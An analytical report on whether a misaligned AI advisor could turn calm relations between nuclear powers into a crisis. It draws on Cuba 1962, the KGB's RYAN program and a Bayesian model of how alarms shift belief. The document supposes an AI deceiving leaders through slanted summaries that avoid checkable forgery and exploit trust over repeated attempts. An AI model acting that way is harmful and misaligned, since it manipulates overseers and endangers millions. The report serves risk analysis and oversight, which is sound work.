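# Could an AI Advisor Create a Nuclear Crisis from Peacetime Conditions?

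## What counts as a nuclear crisis, and what an AI advisor does

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons, their use is a real possibility, and leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example, and the Soviet-American war scare of 1983 is usually cited second.

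Governments now use artificial intelligence to help inform their leaders. An AI advisor is an AI system whose summaries, assessments, forecasts or recommendations reach leaders or their staff, but which has no authority to act. It is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned advisor could help cause a nuclear war by distorting what leaders believe about a rival. This report is about how far an advisor could advance such an aim through advice, assuming it has one. Whether an AI system would ever acquire such an aim is a separate dispute.

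Bad advice could exploit a crisis by making an existing confrontation more dangerous, or create one by bringing about a confrontation that would not otherwise have occurred at that time. The difference determines when bad advice is dangerous. Suppose two rivals spend one week a year in confrontation and fifty-one weeks in calm. If advice can only exploit a crisis, all of the risk falls in that one week, and a government could remove much of it by setting its AI systems aside when a confrontation starts. If advice can also create a crisis, the calm weeks carry risk too. If each calm week is one fifty-first as dangerous as the crisis week, the calm weeks together contribute as much risk as the crisis does. These numbers are only illustrative. Real confrontations between nuclear powers are rarer than one week a year, so each calm week could be even less dangerous and the total would still match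 the risk from crises.

### Crises and nuclear crises

Most quantitative research on the subject relies on the International Crisis Behavior project, founded in 1975 to catalogue crises between states. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, finite time to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. Other versions of the definition replace "high" with "heightened", which better suits the early stages of a crisis.

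All three conditions are beliefs, so leaders who wrongly think an attack is likely are in a crisis by this definition, even if their rival does not think it is in one. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025), which covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, has a companion dataset of one-sided crises, in which one state believes itself in crisis and its adversary does not. Researchers found 109 of them for the years 1918 to 1994. These cases give limited support to the idea that a crisis could begin in one state alone, because in each of them the adversary had said or done something to set it off. An advisor working in calm conditions might have no such event to point to.

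*Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) defines a near crisis, the level just below a crisis, as a situation in which leaders perceive a threat and a deadline but no heightened chance of fighting. Iakhnis and James identified 86 cases between 1918 and 2015 that stayed at that level, including the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Leaders in a near crisis already feel threatened and short of time, so to create a crisis an AI advisor would only have to lead them to expect violence. Iakhnis and James also point out that scholars have explained at length why some crises turn into wars but can say much less about where crises come from, which is the question here.

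Nuclear weapons may play only a small part in a crisis between nuclear powers. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald 2019) sorts such crises into four types along two dimensions. One is how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first, which grows when one arsenal is much weaker than the other and might not survive an attack, or when a state's doctrine rests on threatening early nuclear use. The other is controllability, meaning leaders' ability to decide deliberately how far a crisis escalates. Controllability increases with firm command arrangements, red lines that both sides understand and reliable communication, and decreases with conventional operations that could encounter nuclear forces.

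| Type of crisis | Incentive to strike first | Escalation controllable? | Risk of nuclear use | Bell and Macdonald's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Yes | Lowest | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Yes | Moderate, by deliberate choice | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | No | Moderate, by loss of control | Cuba, 1962 |
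| Firestorm | Strong | No | Highest | A possible US-North Korean crisis |

How to classify particular cases is debatable. Green and Long (2019), in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, accept that nuclear crises differ in kind but propose another way of coding them. Bell and Macdonald's definition is narrower than the one at the head of this section because it requires both sides to have nuclear weapons, but it is also broader because it includes Doklam, a border standoff in which hardly anyone expected nuclear use. An AI advisor that caused a similar standoff would therefore have created a crisis between nuclear powers, but not a nuclear crisis under this section's definition.

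The scheme also suggests that an advisor can influence whether a leader sees an incentive to strike first, though not the number of warheads on either side or the quality of a hotline. Bell and Macdonald count such an incentive only where a leader perceives one. The same false assessment would therefore be more dangerous in a government with a small, vulnerable arsenal, where the incentive is real and the advisor need only point it out, than in one whose submarines would survive any attack.

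### Two kinds of peacetime

"Peacetime" is too broad a word for the starting point because it covers two different conditions. In both, two nuclear-armed states have no current military confrontation, alert or ultimatum between them. The first is friendship, as between Britain and France. The second is quiet rivalry, in which the states have an unresolved dispute and plan for war with each other, as the United States and China do over Taiwan even in months when nothing happens there. A third condition, confrontation, is not peacetime.

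An AI advisor would face very different tasks in creating a crisis between rivals at peace and between friendly states. Rivals already have a real dispute and war plans, and either side's military exercises could in principle be cover for an attack, so the advisor could exaggerate existing dangers. Between friendly states, it would first have to invent a dispute. The historical record suggests that this difference matters, because crises recur between the same pairs of states often enough that researchers on the International Crisis Behavior project have identified rivalries from the recurrence alone.

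In the easier case, however, a crisis between rivals might have broken out anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the advisor created the crisis or exploited an existing dispute. That is why the definition of creating a crisis includes the words "at that time".

### Advice, forgery and action

Writers on AI and war often fail to distinguish between three powers that an AI system might have. A system that can only advise selects, summarises, interprets, forecasts and recommends, using genuine material. One that can fabricate evidence can also produce a forged intercept or a satellite image of something that never happened. One that can act can also, for example, break into a rival's network or send messages in an official's name.

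The question here covers only advice, not forgery. The line between them is not perfectly sharp, but a workable test is whether an original exists. A misleading summary of a real intercept is still advice, because an analyst can compare it with the intercept. An advisor would need forgery once somebody asked for evidence it did not have. If it reported that a rival was fuelling its missiles, officials would naturally ask for the picture, and an advisor limited to words could not provide one. A judgement that the rival's leadership has hardened over the past year may never prompt such a request, since it rests on hundreds of real documents that no official has time to read.

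For advice alone to turn calm relations into a nuclear crisis, five conditions have to hold:

1. Leaders or their staff trust the advisor.
2. Leaders come to believe in a threat.
3. They act on that belief in a way the rival can see.
4. The rival answers.
5. Nuclear forces or nuclear threats become involved.

Each condition depends on those before it, so the chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of the five had an even chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would occur about 3% of the time (1/32). In an existing confrontation, by contrast, leaders already believe in a threat, both sides have already moved, and nuclear forces may be on alert, so most of these probabilities are close to one before the advisor contributes anything.

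The 3% is the chance of success on a single attempt, and an advisor in daily use gets more than one. If the attempts were independent, twenty of them would have about a 47% chance of producing at least one success. They would not be independent, because later attempts rely on staff trusting the advisor, and the first false alarm that staff trace to it damages that trust. How quickly trust falls after an exposed error, and how many errors nobody exposes, matter at least as much as the odds on any single attempt.

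### Where AI advice enters government

The best public evidence about the first condition comes from the CIA. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human took part in the writing, but Defense One's account of the speech does not say this. Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against professional standards and flag trends. According to Semafor, all of the agency's analytic platforms will have them within two years.

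A system that drafts the key judgments of an intelligence assessment is an AI advisor, even if an analyst's name is on the product and, as Ellis insisted, the system does not do the analyst's thinking. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the top of the assessment, and they are often the only part a busy official reads. Ellis also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. An agent that could direct intelligence collection or send messages by itself would be acting rather than only advising.

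On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that agencies must make sure the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable. A few weeks later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the agency could not wait for one that was, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*.

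Less is public about option papers and planning tools. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025) describes military AI as mainly decision support, meaning that the software recommends and a person decides. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller 2026) cites reports that a consultancy and contractors to US special forces have tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. It also quotes Scale AI, which markets a language model to the military for planning operations and for "understanding adversary vulnerabilities". Erskine and Miller argue that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, through intelligence collection and analysis. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that the head of US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, said the first nation to master AI for uses including analysis, planning, and command and control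 would gain a "possibly existential advantage". These sources show where AI-written text could enter the papers a president reads, but not how often it does. Nearly all of this evidence is American, and much less is public about Russia, Pakistan or North Korea.

States have made promises about the last step in the process, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The best-known pledge, made by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, is not binding. In American law, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for a human in the loop.

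How far such promises cover advice depends on their wording. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the Biden-Xi agreement as covering the authorisation and execution of a launch. In a 2022 working paper, Britain, France and the United States went further and promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to include what an AI advisor does, but the working paper does not mention AI, and having an analyst read and approve a machine's draft arguably satisfies the promise. The State Department included similar language in a draft of its political declaration on military AI but dropped it from the final text.

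### Would leaders listen?

Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, thinks that most of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons is misplaced. His June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, responds to simulations in which language models running imaginary states resorted to nuclear weapons. He objects that such scenarios require a leader either to consult an AI about a nuclear strike or to have handed over the decision beforehand, and that no leader would do either. He argues that people who rise to the top of governments are confident in their own judgement and would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear launch.

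He has evidence for parts of this. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed to rely on it for nuclear war could expect to lose office. China's command system reserves the launch decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

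Singer is probably right about the launch decision. But that decision comes at the end of a crisis that other people's routine work has already shaped. Shanahan, a retired air force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that AI in neighbouring systems, such as surveillance, conventional weapons and intelligence analysis, will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and that the people making those decisions may not know it. A language model's output, produced for some non-nuclear purpose, can pass into a broader assessment and then into nuclear planning without being identified as AI-generated. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Isabelle Williams makes a related point in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September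 2026), writing that it is unclear what human control means if the humans depend on AI-generated assessments of the threat.

This reply answers most of Singer's evidence. A leader's distrust of AI is no protection if the leader thinks the assessment came from the intelligence service, and a rule that reserves the launch decision for one man does not control who writes his briefings. But leaders who are too sure of themselves to obey a machine may also reject an alarming assessment, whoever wrote it, if it contradicts their own view of a rival, as it usually will in calm times. Singer's point about temperament therefore still gives some reason to doubt that the second condition, belief in a threat, would be met. Shanahan warns about how the systems connect, but he offers no case in which an AI-written assessment changed a nuclear decision.

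Singer does think AI can feed misperception between rivals, and he supplies the nearest precedent. In the 1950s, Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Neither the "bomber gap" nor the "missile gap" existed, but Singer thinks both beliefs contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. This didn't require anyone to ask an advisor whether to launch a weapon. The false picture built up over years of quiet rivalry, and the people who created it mostly believed it.

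## What the crises of 1962 and 1983 already contained

The missile gap may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, but it did not start it. American officials had known for about a year that the gap ran in their favour when the Soviet Union put real missiles in Cuba. A sceptic could draw a general lesson from this: false assessments make a bad situation worse, but the bad situation has to exist first. Set out in steps, the argument is:

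1. A serious danger of nuclear war requires a real dispute, military forces in motion, short deadlines and mutual suspicion.
2. Advice supplies none of these.
3. So advice can add to nuclear danger only where a crisis has already supplied them.

The first step is plausible because two sides without a dispute have nothing to fight over, and a frightened leader has little to misread when no forces are moving. Short deadlines also leave no time to check a claim, and suspicion makes innocent explanations hard to accept.

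The second step is ambiguous. An AI advisor cannot send a submarine to sea, so in one sense it supplies no forces. But leaders order forces to move partly because of what they hear, as Egypt's did in May 1967 after a false report that Israel was massing troops. Suspicion is entirely a matter of belief. A deadline is partly a matter of belief too, since a leader who thinks an attack is ten days away faces a ten-day deadline even if nobody is planning one. The dispute is the only element an advisor really cannot supply, and quiet rivals already have one.

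The argument therefore depends on the claim that advice does not make leaders in calm times afraid and lead them to start moving forces. The crises of 1962 and 1983 are the obvious cases to test it against.

### The thirteen days of October 1962

Nearly everything on the list was in place before President John F. Kennedy's advisors first met about the missiles on 16 October 1962. The United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba the year before and was running a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. American and Soviet tanks had faced each other in Berlin in October 1961, and Kennedy worried throughout the crisis that the Soviets would answer a move against Cuba with one against Berlin. Since the summer, Soviet ships had been carrying missiles, nuclear warheads and more than 40,000 troops to Cuba. In September Kennedy had publicly warned against offensive missiles there,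 and Soviet officials had assured him there were none.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Even with photographs, officials relied on advisors to interpret them. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that the pictures seemed to him to show little more than a field cleared for a farm, and that he had to take the experts' word for the rest. But other analysts could examine the original photographs, and further flights confirmed the finding within days.

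The Pentagon raised the readiness of US forces worldwide on 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and most of the long-range missiles, went one level higher two days later. By then Kennedy had been taking advice for most of a week. Advice therefore helped bring about the American alerts, but only after the Soviet Union had acted.

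Advice given before the crisis had much less effect. On 19 September, as the first missiles were arriving, American intelligence analysts concluded that Moscow was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba because that would break with its past practice. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed but could not persuade his colleagues. In March the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had proposed a list of pretexts for invading the island, including staged attacks, but the administration did not take up the idea. Seven months later the Chiefs again recommended attacking Cuba, and this time Kennedy had to consider it seriously because Soviet missiles were on the island.

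Specific advice made a difference during the thirteen days. Many of Kennedy's advisors at first leaned towards an air strike. On 21 October the general who would have commanded it told Kennedy that even a successful raid would probably leave some of the missiles intact, which strengthened his preference for the blockade. By 27 October Kennedy had two letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, one conciliatory and one with a harder demand. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev, argued that Khrushchev would accept a settlement that let him claim to have saved Cuba, and urged Kennedy to build on the conciliatory letter. That same day a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisors had earlier agreed to answer such an attack by bombing the site responsible, but Kennedy did not order the strike.

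Slanted advice at any of these points could have been disastrous. Washington did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which an American invasion force might have faced on the beaches. An advisor could have quickly pushed Washington toward an attack, without forging any evidence, by overstating the chances of a clean air strike or describing Khrushchev as impossible to bargain with.

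The 1962 crisis fits the sceptic's argument well but is a weak test of it, because the crisis had a physical cause that cameras could find. It cannot show whether another crisis might begin from a belief. The evidence from March is more relevant, but the Chiefs were openly proposing a war. An advisor that slanted its account of Cuban intentions over several months would have been harder to refuse.

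Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, wrote in his memoirs that Cuba was the only time in the Cold War when American and Soviet forces might have fought each other. The historian Simon Miles cites him in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) and adds that a Soviet missile officer who was in Cuba in 1962 and in Moscow in 1983 agreed. If they were right, the events of 1983 were not a nuclear crisis. But 1983 is still the better test of whether an AI advisor could create a crisis from peacetime conditions, because the fear that year was much greater than the physical evidence justified.

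### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made the search for signs of such a strike the KGB's top priority. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Some Western observers thought the alarm was propaganda, but a CIA historical study (1997) concluded that the fear was probably genuine. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, joined the effort. *Forecasting Nuclear War* contains 233 pages of Stasi files in translation, with commentary by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer.

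The KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that, according to Miles, included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, checks on fallout shelters, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Many of these happen in an ordinary month, so an officer who looked hard enough would find some of them whether or not anybody was planning a war.

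The reporting rules made this worse. The fullest account of them is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on RYAN at the London station believed an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow kept asking for them.

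In March 1984 the KGB's London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". A second urgent message originated with a junior officer listening to the BBC. Headquarters singled out a report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. KGB reports customarily left out their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell that they were reading press cuttings. Similar reports from several capitals were not independent confirmation either, because every station was answering the same questionnaire. The Advisory Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' anxiety produced more reports, which made them more anxious.

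The Board's clearest examples come from the spring of 1984, months after the most dangerous moment. For 1983 the main witness is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. According to a memorandum by the American general Leonard Perroots, Gordievsky said after his defection that some of the station's reports that summer might have inflated the alarm. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department historians' records of the period reprints the memorandum. In 1982 the KGB had given RYAN a high but not an overriding priority. Moscow first told its stations that the work was especially urgent in February 1983, when it also ordered them to keep a permanent watch, according to the CIA.

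### The computer model

RYAN also relied on a computer model, the closest thing the Cold War offers to an AI advisor. The KGB built it in the 1970s to compare Soviet and American power. According to the Advisory Board, it held tens of thousands of weighted pieces of military, economic and political data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. The model scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power, which was fixed at 100. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and comfortable at 70. Below 40 it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

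A low score was evidence only of Soviet weakness. The KGB's analysts linked it to an American attack because they had assumed from the start that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model could therefore have been right about Soviet decline, which was real, while its readers still drew a false conclusion about American plans. Checking every figure in the database would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the analysts' assumption.

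It is unclear how much Soviet leaders relied on the model. The Board suspected that the model appealed to them because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, but it found no sign that they had tied any war plan to the model's output. In 1988, American analysts concluded only that the model's results might have contributed to the KGB's sense of urgency.

Miles doubts that the computer mattered at all in 1983. The East German files describe RYAN as a long research project. A month before the NATO exercise in November, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made, and the services did not settle their final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's chief of foreign intelligence, thought RYAN a waste of time. The two accounts may partly be about different things. The Board describes a model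 of the balance of power that was already running, whereas the Stasi files mostly concern a system, still being designed, for processing signs of an attack. If so, Miles is right that no computer could have warned of an attack in November 1983, but it remains unclear how several years of falling scores had affected the mood in Moscow.

### The autumn of 1983

Soviet leaders had plenty to worry about apart from what was in the KGB's files. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a US missile defence programme. American Pershing II missiles, which Soviet planners feared could reach Moscow within minutes, were due in West Germany by the end of the year.

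On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Miles recounts that Kryuchkov told the head of the Stasi that the Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a reconnaissance mission. Reagan condemned the attack. According to press reports cited by the Advisory Board, Soviet officials decided that his administration had engineered the incident to make sure the new missiles went ahead. Andropov, who now led the country, wrote that recent events had dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve. At the end of the month the duty officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false satellite warning of an American launch.

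From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise, Able Archer 83. Some accounts give 2 November as the start date, but a letter on Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) page corrects this from an American after-action report. New features that year included messages that moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert. Soviet and Warsaw Pact intelligence services watched the exercise closely and flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, well above the number in earlier years. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland stopped routine flying and went on alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them.

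Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer for American air forces in Europe, learned part of this on 5 November. His analysts calculated that if the order applied across East Germany, at least 108 fighter-bombers were armed and ready to take off within half an hour. His commander asked whether to raise the alert level of the American force in response. Perroots advised against it because he judged the evidence too thin. Intelligence that reached him only weeks later indicated that the Soviet alert in Poland had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known this at the time.

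### How close was it?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reached the more alarming answer. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, it concluded in 1990 that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger". It criticised American estimates from 1984 that had confidently dismissed the fear as propaganda. Like the estimate of September 1962, they were too reassuring. The National Security Archive, a research group that fought for twelve years to have the Board's report released, calls the report the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real. The Board was more careful about Able Archer than many later writers. It found the depth of Soviet concern hard to gauge and acknowledged that American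 intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

Miles thinks even this goes too far, and he has Warsaw Pact sources that the Board lacked. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and told their leaders that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Stasi's best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. Several senior Soviet officials later said they had never heard of the exercise or never thought an attack likely.

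The Politburo's agenda is good evidence that its members did not think they had just escaped a war. The later interviews are weaker evidence, because Soviet officials had reasons to deny having panicked. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, insisted in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, yet the Board reports that he described it as imminent in 1984. Miles also emphasizes that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned nuclear, when a frightened army would have stayed ready. But Perroots recalled that on about that date satellite photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters still on alert, and the Board says only that the alert was over by 11 November.

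Miles's main complaint is that the story of a near-war depends on Gordievsky. This is largely true of the claim that Moscow read the exercise as a countdown, since no archive has produced the telegram that Gordievsky remembered. But the evidence for the air alert came from intercepted Soviet communications, and Perroots noted that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert. The *Editorial Note* accepts that the Soviet military reacted differently to this exercise than to earlier ones, but says the reason "remains unclear". So far, there is good evidence of Soviet anxiety and an unusual alert, but not of a Soviet decision to consider striking first.

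### What RYAN adds to the argument

If the Board is even roughly right, the claim that advice supplies none of the ingredients of nuclear danger is too strong. RYAN was an assessment system. It began in 1981, when the superpowers were hostile but not in a military confrontation, and over the next two years it steadily gave officials reasons to be suspicious. It also shaped how much time they thought they would have. The KGB's instructions of February 1983 estimated that NATO would attack seven to ten days after deciding to do so. None of this required forgery, and most of the people sending the reports did not believe them.

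RYAN's own contribution is harder to measure. Andropov was afraid before the operation existed, and American analysts later stressed that the order to collect intelligence came from political leaders' concern and was not solely the KGB's idea. New missiles and American naval and air operations near Soviet borders would have worried Soviet leaders even without reports from London. RYAN probably amplified an existing fear, and the evidence for this is better for 1983 and 1984 than for the first two years.

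A CIA reply to Perroots, also reprinted by the State Department's historians, suggested that Andropov might have had the KGB exaggerate the threat to win the military's support for his rise to power. Gordievsky too wondered whether the alarm was a political ploy. If either suspicion was correct, RYAN would be a precedent for an advisor with an aim of its own, though an AI advisor would lack the standing that Andropov had as KGB chief and Politburo member.

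RYAN also operated within a bitter rivalry, and its readers already believed that the United States was hostile. Each week's news seemed to confirm it. The episode therefore suggests that assessments can bring quiet rivals closer to a crisis, but not that they could do the same to friendly states. Even between rivals, the sequence stopped early. Soviet leaders acted on their fear in a way that the Americans could partly see, but the Americans did not respond. Perroots wrote that the setting was peacetime for Western intelligence officers but may have looked quite different to the Soviets.

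### Fabricated media in May 2025

False material circulated between two nuclear-armed states, India and Pakistan, during their fighting in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck targets across the border, and air, missile and drone attacks continued until a ceasefire on 10 May.

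Fabricated media spread throughout the crisis. In one altered video Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim before fact-checkers exposed it. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes more dangerous material: AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, and fake satellite images of wrecked airfields. It cites a commentary for this, not the recording itself, so the detail needs caution. Nazir and Imtiaz's view that such material could easily have led to a longer war, and possibly a nuclear confrontation, is speculation. There was also a real nuclear signal. On 10 May Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned.

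The fakes all appeared after the killings at Pahalgam, and most appeared after the first strikes, so they exploited a crisis that had already begun. They were also forgeries aimed at the public, not advice to officials. The timing is weaker evidence for the sceptic than it seems, because people make and share fake war footage mostly during wars, whether or not it could do harm in calmer times.

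## How much advice can change a belief that starts out improbable

The fake recording of a Pakistani nuclear alert in May 2025 reached people who already knew that India and Pakistan were firing missiles at each other. In a quiet month, the same recording would have been harder to believe, because people would have thought an alert very unlikely to begin with. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much harder. The example below uses invented numbers, not estimates of any real leader's beliefs, to show how the quantities are related.

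### Beliefs as odds

The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

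later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

The CIA experimented with this rule in the late 1960s to help warn of war. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (Zlotnick, 1972) gives the example of a foreign army moving troops to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the analyst's odds of war double.

The effect of doubling the odds depends on where they started. Suppose a leader wonders whether a rival is planning to attack within the month, and gives this a prior of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) in a crisis but 0.001 (odds of 1 to 999) in calm relations. News of the troop movement, which doubles the odds, raises the leader's belief from 20% to 33% in a crisis and from 0.1% to 0.2% in calm relations. To reach even odds, the leader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in a crisis and 999 in calm relations.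 Whatever level of belief the leader has to reach, the evidence must be about 250 times as strong in calm relations as in a crisis.

The calm figure is a guess, but the crisis figure can be compared with real estimates. On 30 August 1969, after months of tension and fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, the CIA asked six senior analysts how likely the Soviet Union was to launch a nuclear attack on China in September. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk, 1972) reports that two of them said 0.20 and the others said 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.85. The Soviet Union did not attack. The most worried analyst's odds were more than twenty times those of the least worried, although all six worked for the same agency, so a leader's prior may depend a good deal on whom the leader last spoke to.

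### One alarm, and a silence

Now an AI advisor reports that the attack is coming. The leader believes the advisor would certainly raise the alarm before a real attack and raises a false alarm in 1% of months when nobody is planning one. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100.

In 100,000 calm months, the leader would expect the rival to be planning an attack in 100, which would produce 100 true alarms. The other 99,900 months would produce 999 false ones, so an alarm is true 100 times out of 1,099, or about 9% of the time. In 1,000 crisis months, 200 produce true alarms and the other 800 produce only 8 false ones, so after an alarm the leader should be 96% sure that the rival is planning an attack.

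To bring the calm leader to even odds on its own, the advisor would need a reputation for raising false alarms in only about 0.1% of months. It could hardly earn that reputation from its record on this question. By a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 3/*n*, so establishing a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free trials, or 250 years at one judgement a month. A leader who trusted the advisor that much would be relying on something else, such as its accuracy on other subjects.

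Other sources also affect the odds, even when they report nothing. Fisk mentions an analyst who might take comfort from the fact that the Soviet army had called up no reservists. Suppose an independent channel, meaning a source whose errors do not depend on the advisor or the data it used, monitors the rival's bases. It misses real preparations 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there are none. The probability that it reports nothing is 0.2 if an attack is coming and 0.99 if not. A lack of reports therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2, which cuts the odds of an attack about fivefold.

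| What the leader has heard | Belief in a crisis | Belief in calm relations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 0.1% |
| The advisor's alarm | 96% | 9% |
| The alarm, and silence from one independent channel | 83% | 2% |
| The alarm, and silence from two | 51% | 0.4% |

In the crisis, two channels that detect nothing only bring the leader's belief that the alarm is real back down to about 50 percent. In calm relations, the alarm was probably false even before anyone checked. The channels would lower the leader's belief by less if they shared errors with each other or with the advisor.

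The table treats the alarm as equally strong evidence in peacetime and in a crisis, but it may be weaker in a crisis. Zlotnick points out that once a great power has spent weeks threatening a small neighbour, troops moving to the border fit a bluff almost as well as an invasion, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. An alarm based on such signs would have a ratio much lower than 100, though the crisis leader would need a ratio of only 4.

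A likelihood ratio of 999 is also very large by the standards of real intelligence analysis. *A Theorem for Prediction* (Zlotnick, 1967) describes how the CIA reran the months before the Cuban missile crisis using the evidence available at the time. The analysis began in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Most items of evidence hardly changed the odds. In one second-hand report, a Cuban boasted that in September the island would be the "buckle" in a belt of bases. The report received a likelihood ratio of 1.5, after a discount for having only an even chance of being accurate. By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

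So nine months of evidence, during a real and very large military build-up that American intelligence was watching closely, shifted the odds by a factor of ten. The analysts of 1967 also already knew the outcome, and that knowledge, if it had any effect, would tend to inflate the figure. A factor of ten would raise the calm leader's estimate from 0.1% to about 1%.

### A limit on persuasion
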